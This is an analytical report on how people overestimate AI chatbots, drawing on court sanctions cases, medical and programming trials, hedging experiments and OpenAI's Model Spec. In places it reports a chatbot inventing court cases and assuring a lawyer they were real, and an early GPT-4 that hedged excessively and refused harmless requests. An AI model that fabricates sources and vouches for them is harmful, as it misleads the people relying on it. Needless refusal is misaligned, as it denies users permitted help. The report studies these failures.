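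It is less clear how strongly users react to a model's claims about itself. In the experiments on descriptions, researchers made the claims before people used the system, whereas a chatbot makes its claims alongside work the user can inspect. A direct test would be to give programmers the same faulty code, tell only half of them that the model had tested it, and count how many in each group ran the tests themselves.

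## The harms that follow, and how often they occur

News reports of harm from chatbots seldom establish what the person believed about the chatbot. Court records are often better evidence of this, because a lawyer who files false material from a chatbot has to explain it to a judge.

### Invented court cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, needed federal cases to answer this, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to them. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family. On 1 March 2023 the firm filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had given him, at least six of which did not exist.

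Schwartz's testimony is unusually direct evidence of overestimation. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), he said he had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases, he thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. He misjudged ChatGPT's ability, thinking it was looking cases up when it was writing text that resembled them.

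Schwartz had an obvious reason to describe the episode as an honest mistake, and Castel did not believe all of his account. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it. He knew that Avianca's lawyers could not find it either, and he understood from the court's orders that the court had not found it. Castel therefore rejected his claim that until early May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. Schwartz also changed his account of what happened when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and it answered that it was. In May he said that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, but in June he said that the same answer had confirmed his suspicions about it.

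Overestimation can explain the brief, but it does not explain well what followed. Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca questioned them. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted it sooner. He found that both had acted in bad faith, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty. LoDuca, who signed the brief, had overestimated Schwartz rather than a chatbot. He read the brief for style but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

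Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, published the fullest breakdown, using a copy downloaded in October, when the database had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

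The database has fields for the type of party, the AI tool, the false material and the penalty, but none for what the person believed. Many of these people may have overestimated a chatbot as Schwartz did, but there are other explanations. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people who represent themselves often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. They might doubt a chatbot's brief and still file it, since the alternative is to file nothing. A lawyer might know that chatbots invent cases but run out of time to check. In one Colorado case that Vaquill describes, the lawyer discovered the problem before the hearing, so he no longer overestimated the tool when he failed to tell the court and falsely blamed an intern.

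The count also doesn't measure how often AI use leads to fake citations. Charlotin writes that the database does not track the full extent of fake citations or AI use in court filings, so nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed fabrications or how many lawyers used AI without trouble. The trend is also uncertain. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but he may still find more decisions from the later quarters. If the decline is real, the risk per AI-assisted filing may be falling faster than the count, because AI use was growing over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

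Studies that searched court filings directly seem to conflict. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew every year. But an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports no spike in invalid citations across millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before ChatGPT, because people make citation mistakes too.

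Both results can be right. If lawyers' own mistakes made 60,000 citations in a million defective, and chatbots turned another 2,000 good citations into invented ones, the rate would rise only from 6% to 6.2%, a change researchers could easily miss. Sobel, Liu and Park say that telling AI inventions from human errors is very hard at this scale. Their finding makes it unlikely that fabricated cases had flooded the courts by 2025, but there could still have been many thousands of them. Charlotin, who has probably read more of these decisions than anyone, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

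### Patients who do worse than the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants read a scenario, chose a response on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some had to consult one of three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly search engines or websites they trusted, such as the National Health Service's.

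When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people who used the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

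Most of the evidence in the trial points to failures of communication rather than to people trusting chatbots too much. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the whole scenario.

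In roughly half or more of the conversations in which a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. Trusting the models more would have raised participants' scores, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. A participant who copied down everything the model suggested would have been right about twice as often.

That would be a bad way to deal with a real illness, because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant. The participants' own lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so they apparently had little ability to tell the good suggestions from the bad. People can have this problem whether they overestimate or underestimate the model.

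There are a few signs of misplaced trust. When asked to justify their choices, two people seemed to treat the model as human-like, and one answer included the words "the AI seemed pretty confident". In another case, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who believed the second answer could die. People may also have kept their first messages short because they overestimated the chatbot, assuming it would ask for anything else it needed, as a doctor would. But the researchers do not report asking participants what they had assumed.

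Managers who buy medical chatbots for hospitals may be the people most likely to overestimate them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical exam questions about the conditions in the participants' scenarios, and the models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. When another language model played the patients instead, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results in a scenario did not predict how real people would do in it. A manager who relied on either test would expect much more from the chatbot than patients would get.

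The participants in this trial were not ill, so none came to harm. People with real symptoms might describe them more carefully. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing details. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

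### Time that AI does not save

The clearest evidence of a false belief comes from programmers. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025. It recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

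A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, and the developer thought it had taken about 80. METR measured both the time taken and the developers' beliefs about it, so the overestimation is not in doubt. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they were not credulous about the code itself. They lost time partly by reading, correcting and throwing away work they were right not to trust. They misjudged how much the tool helped them overall, and they could have made that mistake without ever accepting a wrong line of code.

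The result comes from a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on projects they already knew very well. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably now saving developers time. Developers from the original group finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers in 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers did not want to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the true saving was larger. Programmers who say today that AI saves them time are probably right, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to accept their estimates of how much.

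People also misjudge the time AI saves on much smaller tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports that people predicted they would use AI for 33% of such tasks, while a separate group with a chatbot available used it for 47%. This gap concerns how well people foresee their own habits. It does not show that they overestimate AI, because they could underestimate how often they would use a chatbot and still judge it accurately.

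A second experiment in the same study tested beliefs about AI directly. One group predicted how long the tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned people in another group to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

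The time AI actually saved was small enough to be due to chance. Participants knew roughly how long they would take alone, but they expected to take half as long with AI as they did. They expected much less from human help, predicting that a highly intelligent assistant would save them only about 11 seconds. They seem to have overestimated AI because they forgot the work of using a chatbot. They spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing their requests and 37.6 seconds dealing with the replies. On the easier tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone.

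Experience with AI did not correct the mistake, at least in the short term. In a third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

The harm here is slight, since someone who used a chatbot for 20 such tasks a day would lose a little over three minutes. The researchers threw out 4.7% of the answers from people working alone because they were wrong or careless, but only 2.3% of the answers from people using AI, so the results are not evidence that AI is inaccurate. Participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and some may have used the chatbot out of curiosity. Longer tasks could easily give a different result, as METR's newer findings suggest.

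### Wrong answers about voting

For elections, there is good evidence that chatbots make errors, but hardly any about what people do with the wrong answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

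Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the ordinary product. The non-profit said it had found similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

These figures are high for questions that have official answers, but the test did not include voters. To estimate the harm, we would also need to know how many people ask such questions, how many act on the answer without checking, and how many of the errors could stop someone from voting. Suppose 1,000 voters each ask one question and 140 get a wrong answer. If half of those 140 check it elsewhere, and one in ten of the remaining errors is serious enough to stop someone from voting, seven people lose their vote. If nearly everyone checks, perhaps nobody loses their vote. Only the 14% comes from the test, and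 the other two numbers are guesses.

The kind of error matters as much as the rate. A voter who goes to the wrong polling station can usually still find the right one that day, but one who thinks the registration deadline is a week later than it is may be unable to vote. Someone who loses the chance to vote this way might still have judged the chatbot's accuracy correctly and been unlucky.

### Counting incidents

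Most databases of AI incidents were not designed to measure how often overreliance does harm, and giving each incident one main category can hide the role overreliance played. Under such a system, the Avianca case would probably go under false information. A crash in which a driver stopped watching the road because the car was steering itself might go under system failure, and a wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match might go under discrimination. A search for overreliance would then miss all three, although in each case a person relied too readily on a machine.

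Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about every incident. They gave three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025. Their instructions defined overreliance as trusting an AI system without adequate checking or supervision, and excluded plain errors, malicious use, and scams in which the victim did not know that AI was involved. All three models classified 147 incidents (11%) as overreliance, and only these were counted. The number of such incidents per year grew as AI spread.

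One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The two sets of labels agreed on 78, which is only moderate agreement once we allow for chance. (The researchers say that half of this sample came from incidents the models had flagged, but their results imply 37 flagged incidents and not 50, so at least one of the figures appears to be wrong.)

On the published figures, the human agreed with the models on about 70% of the incidents they had flagged, and also saw overreliance in about 17% of those they had not. Because the database contains far more unflagged incidents than flagged ones, missed cases affect the total more than false flags do. If those proportions held across all 1,339 incidents, a human would have found overreliance in roughly 310 of them, or 23%. That estimate rests on one person's reading of 100 summaries, but it suggests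 that the models' figure of 11% is more likely to be too low than too high. Ibrahim and colleagues say their labels are suitable for describing trends, but that stronger claims would need more checking.

Neither percentage measures how often people who use AI come to harm. The database collects events that somebody thought worth reporting, so it includes a lawyer's humiliation but leaves out minor harms such as a wasted afternoon. It also covers every kind of AI, including systems very different from chatbots. The labels are based on short descriptions, which may show that someone failed to check an output but can rarely establish why. The labels are therefore evidence of overreliance, but attributing it to overestimation is an assumption in most cases.

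### The objection that the evidence is thin

A sceptic could accept everything above and still doubt that the problem is serious, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and the recorded harms amount to some court decisions, a few medical cases, and experiments in which nobody got hurt. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves acknowledge that empirical evidence is generally lacking and that the known cases of harm are often isolated.

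They reply that the evidence is limited partly because researchers lack valid ways to measure overreliance in ordinary use. They also argue that chatbots are still a young technology, that the early cases should prompt action, and that waiting until harm is common would be wrong, especially for harms that build up slowly, such as loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and emotional dependence.

Those slow harms can also occur in people who judge a model's accuracy correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term overdependence for habitually substituting AI for one's own judgement and learning. They say that overdependence and overreliance can reinforce each other, but that each can arise alone. They consider overdependence less worrying when the lost skill is narrow and the tool is reliable, as with calculators and mental arithmetic. They worry more about language models because people use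 them for writing, judgement and reasoning, which people also need to notice a model's mistakes. The harms of overdependence may turn out to be larger than those of overestimation, but evidence for them would not show that overestimation is common or harmful.

For overestimation itself, the reply is only partly convincing. Poor measurement means we might see little evidence of harm even if it were widespread, but we would also see little evidence if it were rare, so the lack of good measures doesn't support either conclusion. The case for acting early has to rest on other evidence, such as experiments in which people often accept wrong answers from a chatbot, together with the number of people who now ask chatbots about medicine and law.

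The court records are probably the best test available, and they partly support both sides. A few thousand decisions worldwide in more than three years is a small number compared with the millions of documents that lawyers file. But courts are unusually good at exposing this sort of mistake. Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases Mata's lawyers cited because their client was paying them to defeat his claim. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice about a headache, nobody is paid to find the error, and if the person gets worse, they and their doctor may not connect it with the chatbot.

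Hospitals could find out more at modest cost. An emergency department could ask every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it told them, how reliable they thought it was, and whether it led them to delay coming in. It could then compare the condition of chatbot users on arrival with that of similar patients who had used a search engine or asked a relative. Such a survey would miss people who never reached the hospital, and those whom a chatbot had correctly told to stay at home, but it would record how reliable patients thought the chatbot was as well as any injury they suffered.

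## Changing how the model answers

Readers tend to take a plain statement as a confident one, so one remedy is for the chatbot to say when it is unsure. A developer can also train it to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Both remedies depend on identifying the doubtful answers, because a warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers attributed to an invented search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and chose the questions so that exactly half of the answers were wrong.

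One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. In a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a fourth saw no AI answers. Across the first three groups, the answers differed only in their opening words. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

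| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points, but people who saw no AI answers still did slightly better. This is not surprising, because the AI was wrong half the time. Of the people who saw no AI answers, 93% searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

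The evidence is weaker than it looks for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. First-person hedges had statistically significant effects on agreement and accuracy while impersonal hedges did not, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two. When the researchers compared them directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system.

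In a further analysis, which they call exploratory, the researchers separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

| Group | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

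The impersonal hedge had more effect on the answer it was attached to. The first-person hedge seems to have made people warier of the whole system, since those who saw it also caught more of the wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge). Participants' explanations fit this reading. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to limitations of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

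If this pattern is real, the better wording depends on what the user gets wrong. "I'm not sure" may be more useful to someone who overestimates the chatbot in general, while "It's not clear" may be more useful to someone who judges it fairly and only needs to know which answer to look up.

### Hedging answers that are right

A hedge also leads some people to reject a right answer. In the impersonal group, it cost 11.7 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 15.2 when it was wrong. If a model is right with probability $a$ and hedges without regard to accuracy, each hedge changes the user's chance of being correct by

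$$15.2\,(1-a) - 11.7\,a$$

percentage points. This is positive only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, which cost 3.0 points and gained 8.4, the limit is about 74%. A model that was right 95% of the time and put an impersonal hedge on everything would cost its users about ten correct answers in every hundred.

These estimates are rough, and the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A false reassurance about chest pain does far more damage than an unnecessary call to a doctor, so extra hedging may be sensible there. But for most questions, indiscriminate hedging by an accurate model will probably do users more harm than good. After training on human ratings, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 hedged excessively and refused harmless requests.

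### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A better-targeted hedge would appear when the model's internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of such hedges from the experiment in which they told models to write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Each participant saw a mix of the three styles, regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the style happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" matched one between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" matched anything higher.

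| Model | Readers' ECE, default | Readers' ECE, matched | Model's ECE | Readers' AUC, default | Readers' AUC, matched | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.154 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

Matching the wording narrowed both gaps. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap fell from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. Readers of GPT-4o-mini's matched explanations were better calibrated than the model. Results were similar in another experiment, in which 81 people read default explanations that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had rewritten to sound either more or less sure.

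These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, still better than with the default explanations. A more basic limitation is that no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges more than these participants could, or might tire of the hedges.

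Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve either. They got better at telling which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them. A hedge is much more useful to people who can check the answer elsewhere. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could look things up, and they reported searching the web for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without.

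Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its answer worse. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. When they told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it incorrectly wrote that the carts may have different velocities and that the correct answer was momentum.

### Estimating the model's confidence

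To match a chatbot's wording to its confidence, a developer first needs a number for that confidence. Steyvers and colleagues could get one from the model's probabilities because they used multiple-choice questions and very short answers. This is harder for ordinary questions because a model can word the same answer in hundreds of ways, each with its own low probability. Kim and colleagues also point out that users may care about whether a text is true, not how likely the model was to generate it. Steyvers and colleagues' method also required two requests for each answer, one to get the confidence and another to write a suitable explanation.

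Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose it gives the year a bridge opened ten times. Nine answers of 1932 and one of 1936 suggest that it has learned the date, while five different years given twice each suggest that it is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), whom Steyvers and colleagues cite, use a measure called semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning:

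$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. The entropy is 0.33 in the first case and 1.61 in the second, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed.

Asking a question ten times costs roughly ten times as much as asking it once, and the method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. This failure matters for current models because GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* were so consistent.

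The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which these percentages were less accurate than the model's internal probabilities. Recent models still tend to overstate their confidence, and a developer can't fix this by subtracting a fixed amount from every percentage, because models overstate it more on harder questions.

A correction could instead differ by subject. Ibrahim and colleagues mention multicalibration, which adjusts confidence to match accuracy within many groups of questions, not only overall. A chatbot that is overconfident about visas and underconfident about cooking would need a different adjustment for each. Ibrahim and colleagues call this and the other methods promising, but say reliable confidence is still harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems.

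### Putting a probability into words

In the matched explanations for GPT-3.5, "I'm not sure" covered every confidence level up to 65%, so a reader couldn't tell an answer with a 30% chance of being right from one with a 60% chance. Readers also interpret such phrases differently. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants' average ratings across the nine combinations of wording and length. The correlations between pairs of people were about 0.55 for the two older models and 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini, which indicates moderate agreement about which explanations deserved more confidence.

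A percentage would be more exact than words, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty. Words can also mislead people about why a system is unsure. Most participants in their study thought the search engine could not settle the question, but a few thought its maker wanted to avoid liability or that it hedged all medical advice by policy. Someone who attributes the hedging to liability or policy has little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully.

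Long answers make this harder still. If an itinerary contains 20 facts, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. A general hedge at the top would be accurate but would not show the traveller which facts to check. Hedging every line would make the itinerary hard to read, and nearly all the hedges would be on correct facts.

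The model could also change what it explains. Ibrahim and colleagues describe explanations that cover only the preferred answer when confidence is high and include alternatives when it is low. In the invented example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model gave option C a probability of 0.46, so with this approach it would also have presented the case for other options, perhaps including the correct one. Microsoft reports that explanations designed to help users verify an answer have reduced overreliance, and so have the AI's critiques of its own work. It warns that any of these measures can backfire and should be tested with the product's own users.

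### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer when it is unsure enough, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 60 of them, 75% confident in 20 and 40% confident in the other 20, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
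| None | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 75% | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 | 95% |

If a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, a user who believes it is right 90% of the time overestimates it by ten points. If it declines the 20 most doubtful questions and gets 72 of the other 80 right, the user's belief becomes accurate. The user loses eight right answers, which may be a good trade for questions about drug doses and a poor one for crossword clues. If the chatbot declines enough questions to reach 95% accuracy on the rest, the user loses 23 right answers.

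Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers, which would reward a model for abstaining when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. The rule would work only as well as the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. If the model were 95% confident in half of its wrong answers, it would still give those answers at any threshold up to 95%.

Training a model to decline harmful requests is a somewhat different problem. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a copy of the model to classify each response according to written criteria, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because rewarding only refusals would teach it to refuse too much.

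Abstention needs a similar two-sided reward, but that reward is harder to assign. A grader can often recognise a harmful request by reading it. To reward "I don't know" correctly, the developer has to find out whether the model would have answered correctly, and many of the questions people ask chatbots have no reference answer to check against.

OpenAI lists its changes to refusals among its measures against overreliance. It made GPT-4 stricter about requests that broke its rules and more willing to fulfill safe ones, partly so that users would stop disregarding refusals. This seems a weak remedy for overestimation, because a user who takes refusals seriously can still believe everything the model does answer.

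OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to make things up less often. The model answered a request, listed any hallucinations in its answer, and rewrote the answer without them. It then checked the new version and repeated the process up to five times if it still found problems. OpenAI trained the reward model on pairs of original and corrected answers. For other questions, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. Together these measures raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. The errors that remain after self-checking may be the ones the model has the most confidence in.

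### When users get used to hedges

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned that hedging might itself encourage overreliance. Some of its early studies, for which the card gives no figures, suggested that users came to trust the model because it seemed cautious. The model did not always admit its limits accurately, so this trust could be misplaced. OpenAI also warned that users might pay less attention to hedges and refusals over time.

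Kim and colleagues' results partly test the first warning, that hedges on some answers make people trust the rest more. Participants who saw hedges did not accept more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw one. When the AI gave an unhedged wrong answer, 32.8% of final answers were correct in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group without hedges, and the first-person group did better. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness did not clearly rise either.

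Still, at least one participant reasoned in the way OpenAI feared: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The experiment also lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show what happens after a month, when people have had time to form an opinion of the chatbot's caution.

Users may have good reason to take a model's hedges less seriously as the model improves. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 answers, it hedges on 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so 40% of its hedged answers are wrong. If the model becomes right 98% of the time and hedges at the same rates, it hedges on 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only about 11% of its hedged answers are wrong. Users who check those answers will rarely find a mistake, and may well stop checking. For hedges to stay useful as a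 model makes fewer mistakes, the model also has to get better at distinguishing doubtful answers from reliable ones.

### OpenAI's rules and its models' behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five main values, two of which are directly relevant to overestimation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency includes telling the truth about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. The value of human agency includes helping people understand things and make their own choices.

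An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If models follow it, it should help prevent errors such as a chatbot offering to send a reminder when it can't.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec protected users more firmly from emotional dependence than from answers that left out uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline in the February 2025 version. Context alone can override a guideline (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. By the same logic, someone who always asked for blunt one-line answers might have received fewer hedges without realising it. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model,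 and gave it the highest level of authority, which nobody can override in a conversation.

OpenAI's product decisions can also work against the aim of expressing uncertainty. In March 2026, it announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback. The update was also meant to reduce "overly declarative phrasing", so OpenAI was not simply making the model sound surer. But users can easily find a caveat unnecessary because they already believe the answer. OpenAI didn't report in the release notes whether the answers that lost their caveats were right more often than those that kept them.

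According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October 2026 version also dropped most of the detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on what users prefer. People who rate answers tend to dislike hedges, so a model that follows users' style preferences may have to go against them to be honest about doubt.

KIberblick also quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely several of these models followed the Spec. They used models such as GPT-5 to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

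| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These scores are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's later models follow its rules more closely, and Guo and Wolfe report improvements in honesty and transparency in particular. Some of the rise may have occurred because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. The model that did the grading also received the highest score, and it might rate answers like its own more highly. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the tests by importance or by how often such conversations occur.

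The scores provide little evidence about calibrated hedging. There are fewer than three conversations per point on average, and a grader that reads one response can see whether it contains a hedge but not whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. To measure that, a developer would have to give the model thousands of questions with known answers and compare how often it expressed doubt when it was right and when it was wrong.

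The Spec may also give models too little help with difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to make hard choices. Hedging involves many such choices. Under almost any rule, a model would admit that it can't predict next week's lottery numbers, but it is much less clear whether it should mention a 15% chance that it is wrong about a train time when the user asked for a one-word answer.

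## Changing interfaces, instruction and rules

Measures that prompt users to check a model's answers may reduce harm even when the model can't reliably flag its own mistakes. These could include a delay before the answer, a link beside it, a lesson in how chatbots work or a legal duty on the company. Most of these measures risk making people more cautious about every answer, so each needs to be judged partly on whether people also reject more correct ones.

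### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept an AI answer. Medicine used similar steps before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, much simpler than a language model, identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

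Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
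| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

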